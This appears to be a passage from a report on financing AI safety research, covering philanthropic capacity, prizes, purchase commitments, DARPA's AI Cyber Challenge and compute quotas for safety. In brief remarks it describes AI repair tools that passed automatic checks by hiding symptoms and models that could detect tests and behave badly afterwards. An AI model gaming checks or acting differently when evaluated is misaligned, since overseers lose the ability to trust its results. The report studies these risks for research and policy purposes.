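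The collapse of the FTX Future Fund comes closest to a natural experiment. This charitable fund, financed by the owners of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave $18.7 million to named AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange failed that November for reasons unrelated to AI research. The number of safety preprints still rose from 427 to 890 the next year. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the failure, and the surge of interest that followed could have hidden a large loss. Comparing groups that lost FTX money with similar groups that had never received any would be more informative than the total. Howell made similar comparisons between energy companies on either side of a cut-off.

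For now, the growth figures can serve as a baseline and a check on a forecast, but they cannot replace the elasticities from energy and medicine.

### How much new money the field can absorb

The amounts available may soon be far larger than any in the tables. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at that price. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI had both gone public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated at least $37 billion a year. Both estimates cover giving to all causes. If only 1% went to AI safety, that would be about $400 million a year, which could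 nearly double current giving to the field.

The money will not arrive at once, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Spending it well will also take time. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy connects donors with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and does not happen automatically.

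AI safety has a shortage of grantmakers. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in the field. If they had to distribute $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. Much of their work is finding founders and helping to design projects, which takes longer than reading applications. With more money to distribute, some will probably make larger grants to organizations they already know.

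The number of researchers is a tighter limit. At an assumed $400,000 per person, including overheads, $1 billion would pay for 2,500 people, more than twice the roughly 1,100 in the 2025 count. The field would have to recruit widely from outside, raise pay or spend much of the money on computing power. The previous section gave reasons to expect all three.

Resolution's founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, an existing alignment group, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*. Counting its staff would therefore overstate how much the field has grown. Resolution plans to invest heavily in AI systems that do part of the research, so that its researchers can get more done. It expects to need still more computing power or staff later, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient made $52 million depend on hiring and computing needs,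 so it doesn't pay in advance for growth that may not happen.

Other new programs are meant to directly increase the number of researchers and organizations. Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization around it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. The same page announces the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding. It aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September. Reaching 100 would add about a sixth to the 2025 count of technical researchers within a year, almost entirely from outside the field. That would be evidence against the view that researchers are too specialized to change fields, though the mathematicians who volunteer for a new institute are probably easier to attract than those a larger expansion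 would need.

A few organizations could take in most of the new money for policy work. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to use it, and that they have an incentive to protect their position. Donors would then have to overfund those groups or wait. His argument is about political spending, but donors to a research field with few established organizations could face the same choice.

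Donors also have to consider whether the money will last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that the AI model Claude estimated 10%, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's older donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash would cut most sources of private money at once. Another commenter replied that money might then matter less, presumably because AI would advance more slowly.

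That would be little comfort to a safety group that had doubled its staff relying on donated shares. Students choosing a specialty can see the same risk, and some may want higher pay or a longer contract before they commit several years to a subject whose funding depends on a few companies' share prices.

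## Whether prizes and purchase commitments can create a market for defensive tools

Many organizations that need defensive tools can't pay for the research behind them. Hospitals and power companies depend on free software whose maintainers often have no security budget. IFP, a US think tank, argues in the foreword to its collection *The Launch Sequence* that markets tend to undersupply public goods, and that AI companies may have too little reason to prevent the misuse of their models. A government or foundation can create the missing demand by offering a prize for a new tool or promising to buy it once it is developed.

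### Who bears the risk of failure

A grant pays researchers before they start, so the funder loses the money if the work fails. The funder must choose among applicants but doesn't have to define success exactly. With a prize, researchers pay for their own work and the losers get nothing, but the funder must publish a test of success before anyone starts.

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a stated standard once someone develops it. The developer pays for the research and earns money on each unit sold, so it also bears the risk that nobody wants the product. The funder has to set a standard, a price and a quantity.

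*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains why a funder might prefer to pay for results. Researchers usually know more than the funder about their chances of success, so a funder that pays in advance may back the wrong project. Companies also worry that once they have spent money on research and factories, buyers can press them to sell for little more than the cost of production. They therefore invest too little, which economists call the hold-up problem. A binding promise made before a company invests reduces this problem. The paper recommends using such promises as well as grants, not instead of them.

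A prize or purchase commitment has to be credible. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument that could measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but waited until 1773 for partial payment, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. AI safety donors whose wealth consists of AI shares could avoid a similar failure by setting the prize money aside in advance.

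### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England offered prizes for new machinery at its annual shows from 1839 to 1939. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and matched them with British patents. The Society announced its prizes a year before each show, and its engineers tested the machines, for example by harvesting crops on a working farm. The judges withheld a prize if no machine was good enough, as they did in 1877 with a gold medal for a machine that binds sheaves of grain. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won that medal a year later with an improved version.

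Brunt and his co-authors compared entries in the same category of machinery in years with larger and smaller prizes. Doubling the prize money brought about 7% more entries, an elasticity of 0.1. Doubling the number of prizes while keeping their average value the same brought 23% more entries, and each additional medal brought 12% more.

The effect on patents was weaker, and Brunt and his co-authors could not detect one over the whole century. The Society may have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy, which would make the prizes' effect hard to isolate. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle, whatever inventors were doing. In those years, doubling the prize money raised patenting by less than 1%, an elasticity below 0.015. An additional medal raised patenting by 8% and the number of patents that owners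 later paid £50 to renew by 18%. The result for renewed patents weakened when they controlled for prize money offered at the same time.

These elasticities are far below the 0.31 to 0.59 for NIH money and private patents. The prizes were small, covering about a third of the price of a single machine. Entrants mainly wanted the publicity, because a medal helped them sell to farmers. The Society helped good machines find buyers in a market that already existed. A respected public test could also help good defensive tools find buyers among hospitals and companies that have money but can't tell which tools work. Santoleri and colleagues found that a mark of quality without money did not help European companies, but that mark went to proposals, whereas the Society's judges tested finished machines.

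Brunt and his co-authors found no sign that inventors were more likely to switch from other machinery into a category when it offered prizes. Inventors who never entered the contests also patented more in those categories, perhaps because the prizes showed them where demand was. However, the abstract of the published version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas's *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), allows that redirection from other machinery explains part of the gain. Some inventors may also have delayed their patents to coincide with a show.

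Evidence from another British society, the Royal Society of Arts, is less favorable. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand of its prizes from between 1750 and 1850. Inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes, which the Society at first refused to give for patented inventions. The agricultural society let inventors have both a prize and a patent. A safety prize that requires winners to give their tools away could therefore fail to attract the people with the most valuable ideas, unless the prize is large or the tool has little commercial value.

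### The promise to buy a pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that by one estimate was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies could sign ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that promised 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year would receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as an extra payment on its first sales. The designers linked each company's share to the yearly supply it promised because otherwise a single supplier with a small factory could have slowly collected the whole fund.

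GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later increased their supply. Annual deliveries exceeded 160 million doses by 2016, and nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries were receiving the full course by 2018. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped design the program, estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives.

They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this the commitment caused. A vaccine for rich countries already existed, and versions that covered the strains common in poor countries were in late trials when the donors made the commitment. Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international organization bought for poor countries without a purchase commitment. In those countries, coverage with the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage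 did. If it had grown as slowly as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

The comparison involves only two vaccines, which may have differed in other ways. An outside review, *Unjournal Evals*, called for further checks on the estimates. Kremer and his co-authors respond to such doubts by arguing that the vaccine, at $83 per year of healthy life, is so cost-effective that even a small chance of faster adoption would have justified the program.

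Activists also objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and his co-authors answer that paying too much was less risky than paying too little. In one of their calculations, offering $2 would have been worse if it carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. But both companies kept supplying at $2.90, so the authors think at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

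The program is evidence that a promised purchase can speed up the supply of a nearly finished product, but it provides no estimate of the elasticity of research. Unlike vaccines, defensive software costs almost nothing to copy, and most of the expense lies in fitting it into each hospital's systems and keeping it up to date. A promise to buy licenses would therefore reward the sale of copies rather than this work. A promise to pay for each flaw that a tool repairs, once the software's maintainers accept the repair, would come closer to what the funder wants. Charging users a small share of the price would show whether they find the tool useful, as poor countries' payments were meant to do for vaccines.

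### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a prize competition for defensive AI tools from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in free software without human help. DARPA first gave seven small companies $1 million each to develop their systems (DARPA 2024). In August 2024, it announced that the seven best teams in the semifinal had won $2 million each. The top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. These payments total $29.5 million, of which only 29% depended on the final. The first $7 million worked like grants, since the companies received it before showing results.

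Forty-two teams competed in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and seven reached the final. The organizers planted 63 flaws in copies of real software, and the finalists' systems ran unattended for about six days. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). Some early reports give lower percentages because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and repaired 25%.

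The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at first. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later counted 25 in ten software projects, 12 of them with repairs. They had access to the code of all seven finalists and the organizers' records.

In the final of DARPA's AIxCC contest, teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models and repaired 43 planted flaws, or about $8,300 per repaired flaw. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported as the cost of finding and patching a flaw. The $152 figure understates that cost because, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, a judgment on someone else's report, or a bundle of these, and several teams often solved the same flaw.

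One team working alone would have cost less. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent about $103,000 of its allowance and scored 171 points for repairs. Each repair was worth at most 6 points, so the team made at least 29, at a cost of no more than about $3,600 each, not counting staff.

The results do not show how much of this progress the prize caused, because commercial AI models also improved a great deal between the semifinal and the final. Zhang and colleagues tested ready-made tools on the same 63 flaws. A standard program that feeds software many varied inputs found 34 of them. Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant, repaired 33 for about $120 in total when the researchers gave it an input that triggered each flaw. The finalists had a harder task because they had to find the flaws themselves. They found 22 flaws that the standard program missed and made 16 repairs that the ready-made AI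 tools could not. The prize therefore seems to have added new capabilities, but existing tools were enough for roughly half of the planted flaws.

It also rewarded reliable engineering more than new ideas. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin largely because its system kept running while rivals' systems broke down. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that ran reliably using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

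### What became of the tools

All seven teams released their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still largely unusable to outsiders more than half a year after the final. The teams had built them for a cloud environment that the organizers later shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines, and nobody could easily combine one team's method of finding flaws with another's method of repairing them.

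Chin and colleagues, some of whom worked on the winning system, built a common platform and moved that system onto it. The system then found 10 previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight software projects. The platform now has a permanent home at the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group (Diecks, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, 2026). The runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, released a version of its system that runs on a typical laptop (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025).

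DARPA and its partner agency for health research foresaw part of the problem and added $1.4 million for teams that put their technology into real infrastructure software, less than 5% of what they paid for building and winning. The rules rewarded performance in the contest, so the teams designed for that. A later competition could hold back a larger share of the money until outside users have run a tool for a year, which would turn part of the prize into a purchase commitment.

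### Private effort per prize dollar

Supporters of prizes often point out that competitors together spend more than the prize. Brunt and colleagues cite the X Prize for suborbital spaceflight, for which 26 teams spent more than $100 million to win $10 million. The teams spent an average of about $3.8 million each, though a team with an average chance of winning could expect only about $385,000 from the prize. Most of them must also have wanted something else, such as customers, investors or fame. Doubling the prize would probably not have brought in another $100 million of spending.

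The other programs allow only partial figures:

| Program | Money offered | Known private effort |
|---|---|---|
| X Prize for spaceflight | $10 million | Over $100 million, or at least $10 per prize dollar |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million | $1.05 million in model credits for the final, or about 4 cents per prize dollar; staff time unknown |
| Farm machinery prizes | About £1 million in recent prices | Development costs unknown; makers said that even winners lost money |
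| Pneumococcal vaccine | $1.5 billion | Company spending on research and factories unknown |

Staff time was probably the largest private cost in the AI Cyber Challenge. If each of the seven finalists had employed ten people for two years at $200,000 per person per year, figures chosen only for illustration, they would have spent $28 million in total, or about one dollar for each prize dollar. The prizes would have repaid most of it. A forecast for AI safety should treat the X Prize ratio of private spending to prize money as a high figure from an unusually glamorous contest.

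### Free and reduced-price access to AI models

AI companies also subsidize defenders by giving them strong models on special terms. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits to the AI Cyber Challenge finalists. Their own programs are now much larger. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find and fix software flaws, and in June, OpenAI expanded a similar program, Daybreak.

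Through OpenAI's Daybreak, verified defenders could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests than the company's general models. OpenAI also pays researchers to help more than 30 free software projects, including Python and the data-transfer program cURL, fix flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*, OpenAI had scanned 30,000 codebases since March, and its records marked over 500,000 findings as fixed. These are OpenAI's own figures, and some of the fixed findings may be trivial. The magazine gives no dollar value for the access, so its cost per repair can't be compared with the DARPA prize's.

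OpenAI has since announced a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, with stricter safeguards against misuse, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) proposes that experts from different industries meet every four to six weeks to review findings from Glasswing, Daybreak and similar programs.

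Free access to a general model makes a prize less necessary for work the model already does well. Companies might have offered much of this access without public encouragement, because it is a cheap way to win customers. A funder would add more by paying for steps that access does not cover, such as checking repairs and installing them in old hospital equipment.

Cheap AI has already caused trouble for bounties, the standing prizes that many software projects pay to anyone who reports a flaw. Chin and colleagues say that cURL ended its bounty program because reviewers could not keep up with unconfirmed AI-written reports. A bounty works only while reports are worth the effort of checking them. The agricultural society charged some entrants a fee and returned it if the machine was truly new. The AI Cyber Challenge required an input that triggered the flaw and took points from teams that submitted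 too many wrong answers. A funder that pays for repairs will need similar rules.

### Prizes for alignment

Software repair suits a prize because a computer can do most of the judging. It feeds the repaired program the input that caused the crash, checks that the crash no longer occurs, and runs the program's other tests. But these checks pass many bad repairs. Human reviewers rejected 38% of the repairs from one ready-made AI tool and 46% from another, though all of the repairs had passed every automatic check. Some of the repairs hid the symptom, for instance by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without fixing its cause.

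Alignment is harder to test because the goal is a model that behaves well in situations nobody has tried. A model that can detect tests could pass them all and still behave badly later. A large prize would give teams a strong reason to pass the test even if their method doesn't work outside it.

Alignment prizes may still be worth offering. They cost little if nobody succeeds, and they are open to people without a record in the field, whom a grantmaker might overlook. The agricultural society's prizes seem to have attracted outsiders, since established manufacturers complained that newcomers could compete for them. Prestige may also motivate AI researchers more than money does, and the society's medals suggest that a funder can provide it cheaply.

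The best-known alignment contests produced ideas and test cases but no solutions. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked for ways to make an AI model report what it knows even when a false answer would look better to people. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for the most promising, but none solved the problem. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organizers gave 11 entries third prizes of $5,000 each, but no entry met their standard for a first or second prize.

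A funder could copy DARPA's method of planting flaws by training models to pursue a hidden goal and paying the teams that find it. This gives a clear test, but planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident in training. DARPA could compare its planted flaws with real ones that the competing systems found in the same software, but alignment researchers have few confirmed natural cases to use for comparison.

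Prizes can also reward good work after the fact. The agricultural society announced 205 silver medals in advance but awarded 498, because its judges could also honor inventions they had not foreseen. With such awards, judges don't have to define success beforehand, but the incentive is weaker because a researcher can't borrow money or plan a career on the chance of an unannounced medal.

Kremer and colleagues think that purchase commitments for products far from the market may bring larger benefits, but politicians prefer results while they are still in office. Purchase commitments for alignment would face the same difficulty. Kremer and colleagues suggest announcing several commitments together, some for products that are nearly ready and some for distant ones. A government could promise to buy both software repair and a reliable detector of hidden goals in AI models, and would owe nothing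 for the detector unless someone built one.

Somebody would still have to judge the detector. The agricultural society's trials cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, and the expense was a major reason it later held fewer of them. In alignment, the judges would have to be experienced researchers, and a contest with hundreds of entries would take up their time just as people were trying to expand the field.

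## Whether rules can raise the share of computing power spent on safety

AI companies can turn down a grant or ignore a prize, but they have to obey the law. A government could require them to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research. It could also raise demand for safety through audits, minimum standards and liability for harm, and let companies decide how much research that justifies. Economists have measured how company research responds to pollution rules, but for AI they have only economic models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

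### What pollution rules did to company research

In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School suggested that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive by pushing them to innovate. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, related the research spending of 24 groups of American manufacturers from the mid-1970s to 1991 to each group's pollution control spending in earlier years.

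Jaffe and Palmer compared each industry with its own past, because high-tech industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control, which makes comparisons between industries misleading. They found that 1% more spending on pollution control went with about 0.15% more spending on research. Compounded, that implies that doubling compliance costs would raise research by about 11%. They found no effect on patents. The extra research may have yielded little, but patents are also a crude measure here, because the patent office sorts them by technology and not by the industry that produced them.

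The elasticity of 0.15 is an average of very different responses across industries. The elasticity was above 0.8 in electronic components and between −0.3 and −0.4 in fabricated metal products. In a few industries the sign depended on whether Jaffe and Palmer used pollution spending from the previous year or the previous five. Spending is also an imperfect measure of strictness, because an industry may spend a lot either because the rules are strict or because it complies inefficiently.

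A regulator also cares more about research on the regulated problem than about a company's total research. Jaffe and Palmer cite a 1993 study by Lanjouw and Mody, who found that patents on environmental technology rose one to two years after compliance costs did. Kneller and Manderson (2010) found that pressure to cut pollution led British manufacturers to do more research on environmental technology from 2000 to 2006 but not more research overall, so the new work may have displaced other projects. Yang, Tseng and Chen (2011), in *Environmental Regulations, Induced R&D, and Productivity*, found that Taiwanese industries that paid higher pollution fees did more research overall, but that spending on pollution-control equipment had no significant effect.

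Safety rules for AI would probably also change what companies study more than how much research they do. Safety is a small part of that research, so even a small increase in the total could matter. Suppose safety makes up 6% of a company's research and a rule raises its compliance costs by 10%. With an elasticity of 0.15, the company's total research would grow by 1.4%. If all of that increase went to safety, safety research would grow by about 24%, and by more if the company also moved people from other projects. If the increase went to routine product testing instead, alignment and security research might not grow at all.

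Regulation may also discourage companies from developing better safety methods. Jaffe and Palmer mention an older argument that regulated companies avoid developing better pollution controls if they expect regulators to respond with tighter standards. An AI company might likewise avoid developing an inexpensive test for deception if it expected regulators to require the test for every model. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting standards several years ahead and keeping to them.

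### Pledges and proposals for a fixed share

A quota sets the amount of computing power directly, so its effect does not depend on how companies respond to costs. The best-known example was OpenAI's voluntary promise of 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on aligning AI systems much more capable than people.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, 20% of the original amount is 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. When OpenAI disbanded the team, the promise still had more than three years to run, and outsiders had no way to enforce it.

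Later proposals would set the requirement as a share of a company's current resources. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a wider category than alignment and security. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests two legal minimum shares, one for serving outside customers and one for safety research, preferably done in the open. Companies could use the rest for capability research. A 100% minimum for customers would in effect pause capability research. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, give the example of 80% for customers and 20% for all research.

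IFP prefers a conditional rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from that research to serving customers or to safety.

None of these rules is in force in the United States. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 promising internal controls and independent audits. As Gan points out, the accord does not set an amount of computing power for safety research or specify who would give it up.

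### What five percentage points would buy

One way to compare these proposals is Gan's model, which covers 18 months in which AI systems go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Gan assumes that the laboratory initially gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. If research used 73% of the company's total, safety's share of the total was about 4.4%, close to Gan's 5%.

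Two formulas connect the shares to results:

pace of capability research = √(capability share ÷ 50%)

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Each formula gives 1 at the starting shares. The first compares laboratories at the same date and with equally capable models, because total computing power and the models' own contribution to research also grow over time. In the second, the fixed half represents learning that needs no dedicated computing power.

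Suppose a rule moves five percentage points of a laboratory's computing power from capability research to safety. Safety's share doubles to 10%, and safety learning speeds up by 21%. Capability research falls from 50% to 45%, and its pace falls to √0.9, or about 95% of its earlier pace. The laboratory reaches the last milestone after 18.6 months instead of 18, a delay of about 18 days. The delay is short because the laboratory's computing power keeps doubling every six months, which soon makes up for the loss.

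The rule could instead take the same five points from customers, whose share of computing power would fall from 45% to 40%. Capability research would then stay on schedule. In the model, the value of the service to customers also grows with the square root of the computing power it uses, so they would lose about 6% of that value.

The table shows the results of applying the formulas to these two cases and to two of the proposals. The results assume that Bengio's third is a share of research computing power, and that a laboratory with only 20% left for research would divide it between capability and safety in the same proportion as before.

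| Rule | Capability | Safety | Customers | Pace of capability research | Speed of safety learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five points from capability research | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Five points from customers | 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| A third of research for safety | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| 80% for customers | 18.2% | 1.8% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

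A rule that reserves 80% of computing power for customers but sets no minimum for safety slows capability research by 40% and safety learning by a fifth. Safety researchers would still have learned about 7% more by the last milestone, because it would arrive six months later. A government that wants faster safety research therefore needs a separate minimum for it, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

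Gan's assumed formula gives safety learning an elasticity of about 0.27 with respect to safety's share of computing power. The model also assumes that safety learning depends on this share and not on the amount of computing power. If the amount mattered, a safety team with a constant 5% share would learn faster as the laboratory grew, and doubling its share would put it about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be.

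### Who should give up the computing power

Taking computing power from capability research, rather than from customers, delays every milestone and so gives safety researchers more time to prepare. In the five-point example, they learn 25% more than before by the last milestone if the computing power comes from capability research, and 21% more if it comes from customers. But the laboratory also spends longer at each level of capability, and Gan assumes that part of the danger grows with time spent there.

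The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research no longer needs once it has reached its goal. If customers could use all of that computing power at once, their share would jump from 45% to 95%. They would then lose a lot from any delay, and taking the extra computing power from them during the 18 months would do less harm than delaying capability research. If they could use no more than 45%, they would lose little from the delay, and capability research should give up some computing power as well. With Gan's main assumptions, and safety's share raised to about 15%, the dividing line between these cases is a customer share of 63.5% after the last milestone.

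This answer can reverse if the elasticity of capability research to its computing power differs from the one half assumed here. Below 0.31, a cut barely slows capability research, and taking computing power from it loses less than taking it from customers, however much customers could use. Above 0.85, taking it from customers loses less, even when they could use no more than before. The current division also matters, because each percentage point taken from capability research causes less delay when it already has more than 64% of the total.

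Anthropic's accounts suggest that research may take more than 64% of its spending on computing power. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more includes free users and the company's own use of its models, however, so the research share could be below 64%. Gan concludes that extra safety research at a company above that level should come out of capability research.

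Gan also calculates the probability of a catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. Raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% by taking computing power from customers lowers that probability from 75% to 58%. These figures are based on assumed scenarios and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the probability to 40%, another of the project's judgments.

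The model is more useful for comparing rules than for predicting danger. A schedule that starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and falls to 5% by the middle of the capability range lowers the probability to 51%, with the same loss to customers as the constant 14.8%. Early learning reduces all later danger, and customers lose less at the start, when models are weaker and there is less computing power to serve them with. A fixed percentage is simpler to write into law, but one that starts high and falls might reduce danger more.

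### The safety that profit already pays for

A quota adds nothing if companies would have done the work anyway. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models companies paying more for a safer language model, uses the example of travel agencies that lose business when their chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies can pay the language model's provider for a safer version and also do extra safety training themselves.

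The provider may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it chooses how much to spend before it bargains with each agency over the fee, and then has to share the gains from a safer model with the agencies. The agencies tend to spend more than would be best for the industry, because each hopes to take customers from the others. A minimum standard for either side raises spending on safety, but a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

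A simplified version of this model gives an elasticity for fines and liability. Assume that accidents fall with the amount of safety training data according to a power law, as the model does, and that a single company with fixed sales chooses the amount that minimizes its total costs:

total cost = cost per accident × data^(−β) + price of data × data

The elasticity of the best amount of data with respect to the cost per accident is then 1 ÷ (1 + β), or about 0.67 if β is 0.5. Doubling the penalty for each accident would raise the amount of safety data by 59% and cut accidents by 21%. The elasticity of 0.67 is much larger than the 0.15 for pollution rules, partly because it covers only safety work and not a company's total research. The estimate also assumes that the company knows how quickly accidents fall with more data and that regulators notice every accident.

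The calculation, like the model it simplifies, covers ordinary errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Companies can learn from thousands of complaints about bad advice, but they can't estimate the cost of a disaster that has never happened.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares rules of this kind in a model with two competing lines of research, where nobody knows in advance how harmful a technology will be. Liability after harm occurs works better in many scenarios than restrictions imposed beforehand, though the best choice depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. With liability, the government can wait to see how much harm a technology does, which it would have to guess when setting a quota. But liability only gives a company a reason to prevent harm that victims can trace to the company and that it could afford to pay for. A catastrophe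 would probably meet neither condition, which strengthens the case for requiring safety research in advance.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Most AI products pass through several companies, and a rule for one of them can change what the others do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general language model and a second company that adapts it for a purpose such as medical screening. If only the second company has to meet a safety standard, the developer can cut its own spending on safety because it knows the second company must make up the difference.

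In an invented example using their equations, each unit of safety in the finished product earns 2, which the two companies share equally, and each company's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit.

| Rule | Added by developer | Added by second company | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
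| Final product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, final product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

The standard of 1.8 is lower than the safety the companies would have reached without it, and it makes the product less safe. A standard below 1.5 would change nothing, because the developer would earn more by investing as before. A standard slightly above 2 would raise safety but leave the second company with almost no profit.

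In the example, rules work best when they cover both companies. Each company normally stops its safety work too early because it pays the full cost of that work and receives half of the revenue. When the law requires both to do more, each gains from the other's effort, and both earn higher profits and have a safer product.

Backfiring does not occur in the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. The paper attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost formula and their omission of competition between the companies that adapt a general AI model. It is unclear which economic model is closer to the real market, but a government could avoid the danger by including the developers of general models in its rules. Including them matters particularly for alignment, because a company that adapts a model for hospitals probably can't correct goals that the model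 acquired in its original training.

Cheaper computing power can also reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance. The paper measures safety as the odds of avoiding a disaster, and in its model better performance can make safety harder to achieve. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, and each 1% gain in performance lowers safety by 1.5%. Doubling the computing power for both then lowers safety by about 16%. If each 1% gain in performance lowers safety by only 0.5%, the same doubling raises safety by about 19%.

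Subsidies to one developer have similarly mixed effects. A subsidy large enough to leave its rivals no chance of winning lets the developer spend heavily on safety without fear of losing. A smaller one can make the outcome less safe, even when it goes to a developer that takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rivals. A government that gives AI companies computing power should therefore reserve it for safety research, which requires defining what counts as safety research.

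### How a laboratory could meet a quota by relabeling

A laboratory that has to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 10% could move five points to new safety projects, or it could reclassify existing projects, as companies in China did to benefit from a tax change. If it met half of the required increase by relabeling, the true share would be 7.5%, and safety learning in Gan's model would speed up by 11% instead of 21%.

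Much of this relabeling would be hard to call dishonest. A company could reasonably count reinforcement learning from human feedback as either safety or capability research, since it serves both. The AI Futures Project mentions monitoring models in use as a safety measure that needs a lot of computing power, but a company may already do some of it to protect its customers. Work by automated alignment researchers would be even harder to classify, because the same AI systems could also improve models in the same session.

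Current records would not settle such disputes. Anthropic says that it plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6% estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. An auditor would need records for each project and someone experienced enough to judge whether a project's purpose matched its label.

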